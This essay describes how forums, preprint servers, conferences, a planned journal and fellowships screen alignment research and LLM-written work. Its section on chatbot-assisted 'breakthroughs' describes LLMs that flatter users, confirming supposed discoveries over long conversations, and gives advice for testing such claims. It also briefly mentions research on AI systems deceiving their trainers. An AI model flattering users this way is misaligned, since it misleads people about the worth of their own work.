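In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, LessWrong's moderators compared the site to a university and a first post to an admissions essay. They advised newcomers to state their main point in about three sentences and to save fiction and long manifestos for later. They planned to hold posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many. The advice for an author who fell short was to read for about 16 hours, think for about four hours about one unanswered sub-question, and then write again. One moderator was "basically happy" to filter out people whose ideas seemed confused and who would not put in those 20 hours.

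A moderator who has just read a dozen bad versions of an objection may miss the good one. The moderation team acknowledged this risk, writing that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". In a draft guide for rejected authors, they said they tried hard not to reject posts merely because they disagreed, and that critics would do best to address the reasons people hold a view. A reader urged them to distinguish between challenging the forum's assumptions, which is useful, and repeating a stock argument, such as the claim that people can always unplug a computer. That distinction is easy in principle but may be hard to make in a few minutes when a newcomer doesn't use the forum's vocabulary.

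### Rules for text that an LLM wrote

In 2025 a LessWrong moderator estimated that the site was receiving four or five LLM-written posts a day, and said they were evidently much worse than the others. The site's March 2025 policy barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Established users could use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value, checked every claim and vouched for the result. The moderators suggested at least a minute of work for every 50 words and told authors to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

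The policy also covered AI agents, and that part is still in place. An agent may post with a person who puts real thought into the text and vouches for it. It may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

One reader, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL English test, objected that people writing in a second language need LLMs to check their grammar and technical terms, and can't guarantee that the result won't look like AI text. A moderator agreed that the rule affected people unevenly but saw no workable exception, because the team would have to judge each author's reasons for using an LLM, and the prose was often painful to read whatever the reason. Another non-native speaker suggested accepting some grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft. The moderators'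 position is consistent, but it means they knowingly reject some posts for a reason unrelated to the ideas in them.

In March 2026 the moderators replaced most of these rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They conceded that the ban on AI style had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. Authors must now put LLM output in a labelled block that names the model. This includes LLM text that a person edited and human text that an LLM substantially revised. Authors don't have to label code, text that an LLM only lightly edited, or their own account of facts and arguments that an LLM helped them find. The detector checks text outside the blocks. It now automatically rejects high-scoring posts by established users as well as newcomers, at a lower threshold than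 before. Moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly labelled blocks. As of December 2026, these rules appear to still be in force.

The moderators drew much of their reasoning from the LessWrong writer TsviBT, who argued in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that readers want contact with the mind behind the words. Someone who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask what the author meant, follow the view in later posts, and learn whom to trust on which subjects. They can also trace a claim to its origin, and may find that two people who seem to confirm each other both heard it from a third. TsviBT held that the LLMs of 2025 had no such mind, so a person who posts LLM text as their own gives readers nobody to question. The moderators thought the norm would hold even if LLMs have minds, because the person posting did not write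 the sentences and may not believe them.

This argument is strongest for conceptual research, where readers cannot test a claim and have to question its author instead, and weaker for results that others can verify. One commenter imagined a future model that writes a proof, runs it through the proof checker Lean and translates it into English. Readers would care whether the translation was accurate but very little about who produced it. The rules partly allow for this because they don't require a label on code, but the English translation would still need one.

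Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the new definition seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts. He often dictates a draft, has an LLM turn the recording into prose that resembles his earlier writing, and then edits it. The moderators replied that light cleanup of a transcript was fine and that his posts had scored zero on the detector. Authors who used an LLM more heavily could ask in advance for permission to omit the label. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as if they had written every word. A moderator answered that people, including many of the site's established users, are surprisingly bad at judging this.

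In practice, the rule depends more on the detector and on moderators' ability to recognise LLM prose than on the written definition. Nanda could raise his case in the comments and get an answer there, but a newcomer whose post the software has rejected must persuade a moderator by private message.

The rules also don't require a label on LLM-assisted research if a person writes it up. The moderators had earlier highlighted a post about solar storms that readers cited as an example. One reader later reported that an expert had found its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator tentatively accepted that the post had too many errors, but thought the main thesis was sound and that complaints about the LLM missed the point. If the expert was right, the moderators wrongly accepted the post, and a ban on LLM prose would not have prevented that.

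### Labels instead of rejections

The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often write about risks from AI, chose a milder rule. Its moderators first asked authors to disclose LLM text. Some authors disclosed trivial uses, while others posted generated essays with a note claiming they had edited them substantially. On 3 July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, scores each post, and the forum labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can see the label on a draft before they publish, which helps honest authors correct a mistake but also lets others revise until the label disappears.

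LessWrong's rule takes up moderators' and authors' time, while the Effective Altruism Forum's leaves more of the filtering to readers. One daily reader complained of finding 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users and many of them fully AI-generated. The reader wanted the forum to delete the generated posts because genuine newcomers were getting lost among them. Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week, replied that some ideas would never become posts without an LLM's help, and that critics were condemning text they had not read. The head of the team that runs the forum saw no clear case for treating all AI-written posts as bad, and pointed to a good one that two authors had dictated to an LLM.

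A labelled post at least stays on the site, where someone may notice that it is good. But if readers skip labelled posts, the author is not much better off than one whose post is on LessWrong's list of rejects. Neither forum seems to have published how many people read labelled posts.

### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Some people submit posts believing that they and an LLM have made a scientific discovery. LessWrong's moderators see enough of these posts to have a rejection reason for them, called the "LLM sycophancy trap". In September 2025, the LessWrong writer eggsyntax published advice for such authors, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. Typical signs are that the LLM has confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation, the author has never published peer-reviewed work in the area, and the theory combines several fields in new terminology, often with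 words such as "recursive", "quantum" or "coherence".

The first check takes a few minutes. The author gives a summary to a leading model they haven't discussed the idea with and asks for a critical analysis, without revealing whose idea it is. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take it back to the LLM they first discussed the idea with, because its reply may explain the criticism away. Next, the author states a falsifiable hypothesis, publicly records its predictions, and runs the experiment. The author should write up the idea, as briefly as possible, and ask people for comments only after completing these steps.

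A commenter thought the second step gave an unrealistic picture of science, since scientists also make observations, build instruments and explain existing results. He would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the field and has done the work needed to make the idea useful to others. The advice on experiments fits conceptual alignment research badly for the same reason. Eggsyntax accepted much of this but feared that anyone in the trap would seize on an exception.

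Eggsyntax recommended GPT-5-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 as critics, and said an idea shouldn't be dismissed just because an LLM was involved. When one commenter doubted that LLMs could produce or verify anything novel, eggsyntax called that too strong, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have since shown it was wrong. A stranger who claims a discovery made with AI therefore deserves less automatic suspicion than in 2025. A fresh critic and a test that could fail are still useful checks, even if AI is good at research, and today's models should be better critics than the two eggsyntax named. Eggsyntax excluded pure mathematics from the experimental step, where a proof checker provides the test instead.

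### The dispute over automated alignment research

Shortly before the March 2026 rules took effect, a LessWrong user argued that they would drive away the best automated alignment research, meaning research that AI systems do largely by themselves with some human guidance. Anyone who tried it would have to get good results and also persuade people to read a post marked as AI writing, and the people best at getting results may be unknown on the forum. The user asked why anyone would spend months guiding an AI system through a research project if the write-up was then grouped with careless chatbot essays. The user suggested giving established members credit that they would lose if they posted rubbish.

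A moderator answered by pointing to the list of rejected posts and asking whether the site would be better with unmarked text of that kind. The moderator also thought that current LLMs could not yet automate alignment research, let alone so cheaply that an expert's time would be the main expense. An expert who had checked the work could write it up, or vouch for it so that people would read it. If AI systems could do such research, the forum would have to rethink far more than its posting rules. The moderator thought there was a more than 80 per cent chance that the large laboratories would get there first.

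The user replied that academics outside the labs were already using automation to produce papers, and that new technology spreads unevenly, so useful work could appear well before any general change. That seems a fair criticism of the moderator's timing, since the moderator's answer relied on what LLMs could do in early 2026 and AI research ability has advanced a great deal since. But the most striking results have been in mathematics, where a program can check the proof. A competent person would still have to read automated conceptual research, and the moderators are trying to ration that reading.

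The rules allow an established user to publish a post made up entirely of labelled blocks, and a commenter reported that readers had upvoted some of these. An unknown researcher is less likely to get a post written with AI accepted, because the moderators hold first posts to a higher standard and think that those co-written with AI will usually fall short of it.

### The Alignment Forum's second gate

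The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site that the LessWrong team opened in 2018 for established researchers. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong posts appear on it. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, the forum had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Because members can promote posts, their role is closer to a curator's than an author's, and many people with work on the forum are not members. Even someone who does excellent alignment research for a living may not qualify. The team usually waits to admit a person until several members are excited to see their work.

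In an early survey, 34 users rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical work of the kind done at established institutes averaged 4.4, and new machine-learning work of the kind done at large laboratories averaged 4.2. Formal work whose relevance to alignment was doubtful averaged 3.5, and ideas clearly unrelated to alignment averaged 2.2. The sample was small and included only existing users, but the ratings suggest that readers would have some interest in a theorist with an unfamiliar approach, though less than in someone working on a known agenda.

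Before August 2021, outsiders could not submit posts directly to the forum. A PhD student in interpretability complained of applying for membership three times without an answer. The student said they reached the team only through a personal contact, who learned that nobody was currently responsible for admissions. The student had co-authored a post on the forum but could not reply to comments on it, and had found it easier to publish a safety paper at an AI conference and discuss it with other researchers. The student warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club, and that academics already sceptical of AI safety would take it less seriously if they had to go through a site about rationality to join in.

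A member of the team apologised and blamed the missing replies on a bug and a misleading form. The form collected information for later rounds of invitations, and the team had never meant to answer each application. The member defended the closed design, saying that nearly all the researchers consulted during planning had said they would not take part in an open forum because open forums are usually so poor. The team had also considered trial memberships and submission queues, but these took too much moderation, and people who had used them elsewhere disliked them. The member added that most academic discussion is closed too. The student replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, so a high standard there does not shut out strangers in the same way.

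The team's evidence came from its own conversations, so outsiders cannot check it, but the concern is plausible because a forum that the best researchers ignore is of little use to newcomers. In August 2021 the team nevertheless introduced a submission queue. Non-members can now submit a post directly, and the team promises to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. Meanwhile the post appears on LessWrong, where members' comments can help the team decide. The promised replies address much of the student's complaint about silence, though membership is still by invitation. The team openly accepts that it will wrongly reject some posts so that researchers can trust the rest to be worth reading.

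An unknown author must get a post accepted on LessWrong before it can be promoted to the Alignment Forum. The same team runs both forums, and support on LessWrong counts towards promotion, so their judgments are unlikely to be independent. This helps good posts that LessWrong's readers like, because they don't have to win over a new audience, but it doesn't help those that LessWrong's moderators wrongly rejected.

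### Looking for mistakes among the rejects

In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whom LessWrong had rejected wrote that a personal blog was no substitute, because the purpose of posting was to get feedback. The newcomer was willing to hear that the ideas were mad but wanted an explanation a beginner could follow, and wondered how many others had been turned away too. Another author reported being rejected for LLM writing despite not having used an LLM. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member who had read the moderators' notes on rejected posts was surprised by how many cited suspected LLM text, and supported the rule but worried about borderline cases. These accounts describe the process from outside, but they can't establish how often it goes wrong, since people who write bad posts also tend to think their work deserved better.

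The list gives some idea of volume but is easy to misread, because software made the great majority of the rejections for LLM writing. In the dispute about automated research, the user counted about a dozen such rejections made by hand in six months, compared them with the 507 posts the site accepted in February 2026 alone, and concluded that the problem was small. At the 2025 rate of four or five LLM-written submissions a day, the site would have received more than 700 in six months.

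When the list opened in 2023, one reader looked through it and gained respect for the moderators. The list included an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, mediocre fiction about AI, and beginners' questions that would have been fine if they appeared once a month. The reader was only browsing and did not try to estimate anything. Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit, although the moderators invited people to look for their mistakes.

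An auditor could take a random sample of rejected posts, mix in accepted posts by newcomers, and remove the names, votes and verdicts. Readers who work on different research agendas would judge which posts belonged on the site. This would also test the guess by Wentworth and Hubinger that people with opposed views of alignment mostly agree on a minimum standard. The readers would need more than a few minutes per post to avoid repeating the moderators' mistakes.

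Even a sample of several hundred rejected posts could mislead the auditors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the moderators accept 40 valuable posts by newcomers in a year and reject 2,000 posts, of which 18 are valuable. A random sample of 300 rejects would miss all 18 about 5 per cent of the time. So if the auditors found nothing of value in such a sample, they still could not confidently rule out that the moderators had rejected 18 of 58 valuable posts, or nearly a third. They would do better to sample more heavily from the posts that moderators rejected by hand for muddled reasoning or for ignoring earlier discussion, where good work by outsiders is most likely to be, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

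The LLM detector is easier to test. LessWrong's archive contains many first posts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and people must have written almost all of them without an LLM. The moderators could run the detector on these posts at the present threshold and publish the share it would reject. That share might understate how often the detector wrongly rejects posts by today's newcomers, some of whom have picked up the style of the chatbots they read every day.

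## Preprint servers, conferences and a new alignment journal

Many academics regard forum posts as informal, so alignment researchers who want a wider audience submit papers to machine-learning conferences or post them on arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Since late 2025, arXiv and at least one leading machine-learning conference have tightened their rules because they were receiving so many papers written with LLMs.

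### How arXiv screens papers

arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the server, but they do not peer-review it. They are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, and they look at each submission before it appears. They may decline a paper that seems unoriginal, insignificant or carelessly prepared, or that contains no substantive research. They may also decline research proposals, which could include a new alignment agenda that has no results yet. They do not give feedback on papers. An author can appeal, but arXiv sometimes insists that a conventional journal accept the paper first, and it gives no reasons for its decision on the appeal.

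In October 2025, moderators of arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new result. arXiv's staff presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. According to 404 Media, they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month and complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The complaint was about reviews, but the rule also covers position papers, the natural form for a conceptual argument about alignment.

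Until January 2026, a newcomer with an academic email address could submit to arXiv without further checks. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, a change meant to reduce fraudulent submissions. An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years earlier. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but they don't have to read it closely or check that it is correct. arXiv asks them to refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or the work has no connection to current research in it. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, authors may get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have already claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

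In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples include references to nonexistent papers, or a leftover LLM note with instructions to fill in the real numbers. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The demand for clear evidence protects careful authors from false accusations, but it also lets someone who checks the references post a worthless LLM-written argument without risking a ban.

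Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month to arXiv, with no more than three in progress at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions grew about 10 per cent a year from September 2016 (9,869) to September 2024 (20,569), then about 40 per cent a year to September 2026 (40,363). The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

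### What the monthly cap does

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. Avasthi (2026), who drafted her essay with an LLM, replied that arXiv should restrict those authors instead of everyone. She added that the cap applies to all categories, even though submissions to the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled.

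The cap is also easy for groups to avoid, though not for a student posting several thesis chapters alone. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, wrote in a summary of the rules that arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, and that rejected papers count too. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi noted that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers, can do the same.

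The cap can lower total submissions only if many papers come from people who would otherwise submit more than two a month and who don't have co-authors submit the extra ones. Even if the total keeps rising, moderators might benefit if the few authors who took up so much of their time now submit less.

Avasthi also objected to arXiv's complaint about thin papers, because a negative result or a single figure with its data can help another laboratory long before a polished paper would appear. She would give faster treatment to submissions that include raw data, code and a record of how the work was done. This would suit experimental alignment research, but a conceptual argument has no data to attach. Its author could supply drafts and notes, though an LLM can write those too.

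### Who has most trouble getting onto arXiv

An outsider with one alignment paper will rarely reach the monthly cap, so the endorsement rule is a bigger obstacle. On paper, the rule treats people more equally than the old one because a university address no longer guarantees entry. But a doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher with a disability describes asking arXiv for an accommodation and proposing a provisional route with internal review. arXiv's staff replied that they could not make exceptions. This one account doesn't show how many competent authors fail to find an endorser.

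The rule on position papers hurts conceptual research most. Researchers who do this work have to convince peer reviewers before they can post, although many people use preprint servers to get comments before peer review. The rule also makes arXiv less independent of the conferences. If a conference wrongly rejects a position paper, arXiv's moderators will now usually reject it too, whatever they think of it.

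Authors can post such papers elsewhere. Stanford authors can deposit them in the Stanford Digital Repository, which assigns each a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easy to cite. People without an institution can get a DOI from Zenodo, a general repository where the open letter appeared. But much of arXiv's value to an unknown author is that it brings a paper to the attention of everyone who follows new work in a field, and a general repository does not do that.

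In November 2025 SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and stopped accepting new papers about AI models, tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI. Its moderators made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and for some empirical studies of AI in society. The pause lasted about three months, as planned. SocArXiv's director, Philip Cohen, said it was meant to reduce the moderators' workload, encourage authors to submit elsewhere and give the team time to write a policy on AI. That policy relies on human judgement instead of automated detection.

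Excluding a whole subject saves time because moderators can recognise it from a paper's title, but it rejects good papers along with bad ones. SocArXiv's pause would have excluded even a careful paper on how societies might govern superintelligent systems. The harm was probably small, since the pause was short and most alignment researchers publish elsewhere. A similar pause by arXiv's AI category would do far more damage.

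### What machine-learning conferences accept

Conference reviewers read papers more closely than arXiv's moderators do. The organisers of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, say that reviewers judge whether a paper's claims have convincing evidence and whether its finding is significant. They call the first judgement mostly objective and the second entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's shared taste. An alignment paper that reports a lower rate of flattery in a language model fits this process well, because most machine-learning reviewers know how to assess the experiment and see why it matters. A paper about how more capable systems might deceive their trainers fits less well, because a reviewer who finds no mistake in it may still think the problem is imaginary.

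The people planning a new alignment journal think machine-learning conferences publish some strong alignment work but favour short-term capability gains over long-term understanding. They also think the conferences' reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. They say workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside conferences, sometimes host high-quality alignment research but filter it badly. Workshops are also expensive to attend, and their papers count for little in an academic career. These critics are setting up a competitor, so they have a reason to emphasise the faults. Neither the conferences nor the workshops appear to publish separate acceptance rates for alignment papers, so the criticism is hard to check.

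The most relevant figures come from the position paper track that the NeurIPS conference opened in 2025, which covers all of machine learning. NeurIPS (2025) reported nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 were left, and the organisers accepted 40, about 8 per cent. They wanted each accepted paper to get a lot of attention and wide discussion, so they rejected some papers of high technical merit that few people had the expertise to discuss. This policy puts specialised alignment arguments at a disadvantage, even good ones. Any of the 456 rejected papers not already in arXiv's computer science section would soon have needed acceptance by another journal or conference before they could be posted there.

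The organisers also had trouble running the track. They checked each early rejection in two independent passes, but NeurIPS apologised for giving authors only a few notes of explanation, and sent a few rejected papers to review after further debate. About 35 per cent of reviewers did not respond. NeurIPS acknowledged that many people had seen a bias against technical topics, and for 2026 it promised acceptance standards closer to those of its other tracks, a wider range of reviewers, and a chance for authors to answer them. The new criteria put more weight on how well authors argue, and call for evidence. An alignment theorist has a better chance under these rules, though reviewers may disagree about what counts as evidence for a claim about systems that do not exist yet.

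ICLR reported that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions came from newcomers, meaning that no author was qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. If few other papers were rejected early, newcomers wrote roughly one in twelve accepted papers. The organisers described many of these as excellent.

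For 2027, ICLR allows only one submission without a qualified author, the rule whose effects Arbuzov and colleagues simulated. It defines new authors by whether they have published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. The organisers admit that this definition can include established researchers from other disciplines. An economist with twenty years of publications who turns to alignment would count as new. The organisers also worry that newcomers will get around the rule by adding a qualified co-author who did none of the work.

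The organisers set these limits partly because they think current AI systems are bad at choosing research questions, even when their answers are correct. The organisers cite complaints from the chairs of another conference about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". Alignment researchers work on both theory and interpretability, so reviewers may now be more suspicious of genuine papers in those areas.

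### An AI check for authors

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI review for its 2026 edition so that they could find errors before reviewers did. The tool was built on Google's Gemini model and optimised for checking mathematical rigour. Only the authors and the people running the scheme could see the result, so a bad report could not count against a paper.

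Such a tool does less for a conceptual alignment paper, and it cannot show whether the submitter understands the paper. Alignment reviewers could ask authors to explain their work on video, which a newcomer could do without an endorser or a publication record. But an author can read out an LLM-written explanation. A live conversation about the best objection to the paper would be a harder test, though it would take more of the reviewers' time.

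### The planned Alignment journal

A group led by managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel is setting up a peer-reviewed journal called *Alignment*. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Scott Aaronson. The journal will begin with conceptual and theoretical research, such as theories of agency, safety proofs and the theoretical basis of interpretability, along with related experiments. The organisers chose this focus because they think conferences serve such work badly. They want to assess papers by whether they are sound and deepen understanding.

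The journal's organisers intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $600. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, which would bring the cost of reviewing 100 papers to $300,000. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the same money would pay for between one and a half and six papers.

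Each accepted paper will carry a second abstract, written by a reviewer, to help people decide whether to read it. The reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors don't have to agree with this abstract, and they may withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change it. One example is Daniel Herrmann's abstract for a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent using a particular decision theory would choose not to modify itself. Herrmann explained why the definition of a fair decision problem could be useful, then warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed.

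A reviewer's abstract suits a field without common standards. Readers learn from an ordinary acceptance only that a paper passed, and they may take it as an endorsement. With a reviewer's abstract, an editor can publish a paper worth reading and let a specialist say how far to trust it. The organisers hope this will allow a fairly modest bar for acceptance, with awards for the best work. Readers will not get the same help with rejected papers, even though a good explanation of why an argument fails can be just as useful.

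Finding suitable reviewers is difficult in a field that draws on philosophy, economics and computer science. The journal plans to announce each paper once it has passed an editor's first check, and any researcher may then volunteer to review it or suggest someone else. Editors will still assess the candidates' expertise. This process could find qualified reviewers whom alignment researchers don't know, such as a biologist for a paper that needs one. People with a strong view of an author or an agenda are also more likely to volunteer, so editors will have to watch for bias. Reviewers will be anonymous while they work, and the journal will name them by default if it accepts the paper. The organisers concede that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper and remain anonymous.

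Authors and reviewers may use AI tools freely, but they are responsible for what they write, and reviewers must disclose any AI use. The editors plan to use LLMs to search for reviewers and to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm. If the error finder proves reliable, it may eventually return papers automatically to authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. Software that detects AI-written text will only prompt an editor to look more closely, whereas LessWrong's detector can reject a post by itself. Reviewers may get a report from a commercial AI service, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't sway their first judgement.

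A trial at the AAAI conference in 2026 supports this cautious use of AI reviews. Organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, at less than a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, which are the main points of dispute in conceptual alignment research, though later models may do better.

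The journal's organisers tested payments and reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, which, plus the abstract, came to roughly $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers argued little over the abstracts. First reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. The trial shows that people will work this way, but not that payment improves reviews, because the organisers reported no unpaid group for comparison.

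It is unclear whether the journal has opened. When the organisers announced it, they expected to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and to eventually publish papers within about a month of submission. Their planning posts contain no call for papers or published articles.

If the journal does open, its scope will leave some gaps. One researcher asked whether it would accept speculative philosophy written before the author's ideas were settled, arguing that the most important questions in alignment are of that kind. An organiser answered that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. This policy is a sensible way to earn respect from mathematicians, but it leaves the least testable work on the forums. The journal also will not accept replications of experiments at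 first, although some evidence about alignment papers suggests the field needs them.

### What published papers can show

Navaie's pilot found no independent verification in ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations in some substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met his standard for transparency, and only one met his standard for complete reporting. Navaie argues that independent verification cannot be common in the field, because the upper bound of his confidence interval for the rate is about 28 per cent.

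This conclusion is too strong for so small a pilot, especially since Navaie was also proposing a code that calls for more verification. Seven of the papers concerned either training models on human feedback or testing them for unsafe behaviour, two concerned interpretability and one robustness, so the sample contained no conceptual research. The measure also counts only checks that a paper cites, which can include an outside audit done before publication but not a later replication by another laboratory. Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second person coding each one. Finding later replications would also require a search for work that cites the original papers.

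His proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers against each principle on a three-level scale. Authors with dangerous or commercially secret details could disclose them at one of four levels, instead of choosing between full publication and silence. A high score would mean that outsiders can check a safety claim, not that the system is safe. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between raters was 0.79, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show that papers with higher scores are more often right.

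In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a much larger survey of peer-reviewed research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a wide range of practical work on the safety of current systems and argued that AI safety should not be equated with preventing human extinction. Limiting the survey to peer-reviewed papers gave them a clear selection rule, but it excluded forum posts, many laboratory reports, and preprints that authors never submitted or that conferences rejected. Much of the early work on advanced AI falls into these groups, including the 2019 preprint on deceptive alignment. The survey therefore covers only work that passed review, and if conferences favour experiments on current models, it will make such experiments look more typical of the field than they are.

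Publication records have the same limitation as a way to judge venues, because they leave out the good papers a venue rejected. If two conferences each published 100 good alignment papers, their proceedings would look equally impressive even if one had wrongly rejected 10 others and the other had wrongly rejected 300. Someone would have to read the rejected papers to tell the two conferences apart.

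ICLR is the best place to study what happens to rejected alignment papers, because it publishes them with their reviews and, at the end of the process, the authors' names. For example, a researcher could collect the alignment papers it rejected in 2020 and find out which later appeared elsewhere, which other people built on, and what the reviewers had objected to. The Alignment journal's public announcements would allow a similar study of papers it reviewed but never published. No such record exists of people who could not find an arXiv endorser, since their papers never reached a moderator.

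## Fellowships, grants and laboratory hiring

Fellowships, funders and laboratories have to guess what a person will do next, whereas a reviewer can judge a paper by reading it. Many newcomers to alignment research start through MATS, a twelve-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs them with established researchers. Its mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits, so fellows who do well become known to the organisations that hire.

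MATS is also unusually well documented. Thirty-one unsigned analyses of its selection data (2026), apparently written to help staff redesign the process, cover five rounds of applications and mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS first used an LLM to remove applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then had an LLM score the remaining applications against written criteria, and most of those who went on to apply to individual mentors had scored highly. The mentors read those applications, set tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, published by MATS, gives the numbers.

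| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first LLM screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other follow-up | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the MATS applicants never reached a mentor. On the empirical track, which most people chose, research skills made up 50 per cent of the central score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research-skills part by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the mentors' work and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone who scored 2.5 out of 4 on everything would keep that score if their experience was directly relevant but drop to 2.0 if it was distant. Applicants who reached the mentors averaged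 about 2.5. The reduction makes sense for mentors who need help with existing projects, but it counts against a biologist or economist who might bring an unfamiliar approach.

Mentors ranked 75 of the 687 people who chose the theory track, and 36 got offers. On the empirical track, they ranked 147 of 1,683, and 107 got offers. The comparison is rough because people could choose several tracks, but it suggests that the theory track lacked places more than it lacked applicants whom mentors liked. Some newcomers also complain that most mentors want help testing a specific hypothesis and have no room for someone who wants to think about intelligence more generally.

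For the winter 2027 round, MATS asked applicants for two long written answers and gave them a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. People who advanced on the empirical track took one or two standard assessments of coding and research taste (judgement about which research is worth doing). The coding assessment lasted three to five hours. Mentors could then add their own interviews and tests, and a matching process combined their rankings with the applicants'. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use LLMs to write any part of an application unless a test allows it. MATS contacts references only for applicants who get far enough, and sends the references its own questions instead of asking for a letter.

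MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Some of them would probably have done so anyway. In a 2025 survey that drew 123 replies, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that a place at MATS has become a credential, which rejected applicants miss out on along with the twelve weeks of research.

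### How Anthropic selects fellows and staff

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. Applicants send a résumé, professional references and work samples, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. They then go through a reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and finally a research discussion. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace that hosts many of the fellows, manages the application process for Anthropic.

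More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 65 per cent of them published work from the fellowship and that over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company full-time. Its announcement does not include the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot work out how selective the programme is.

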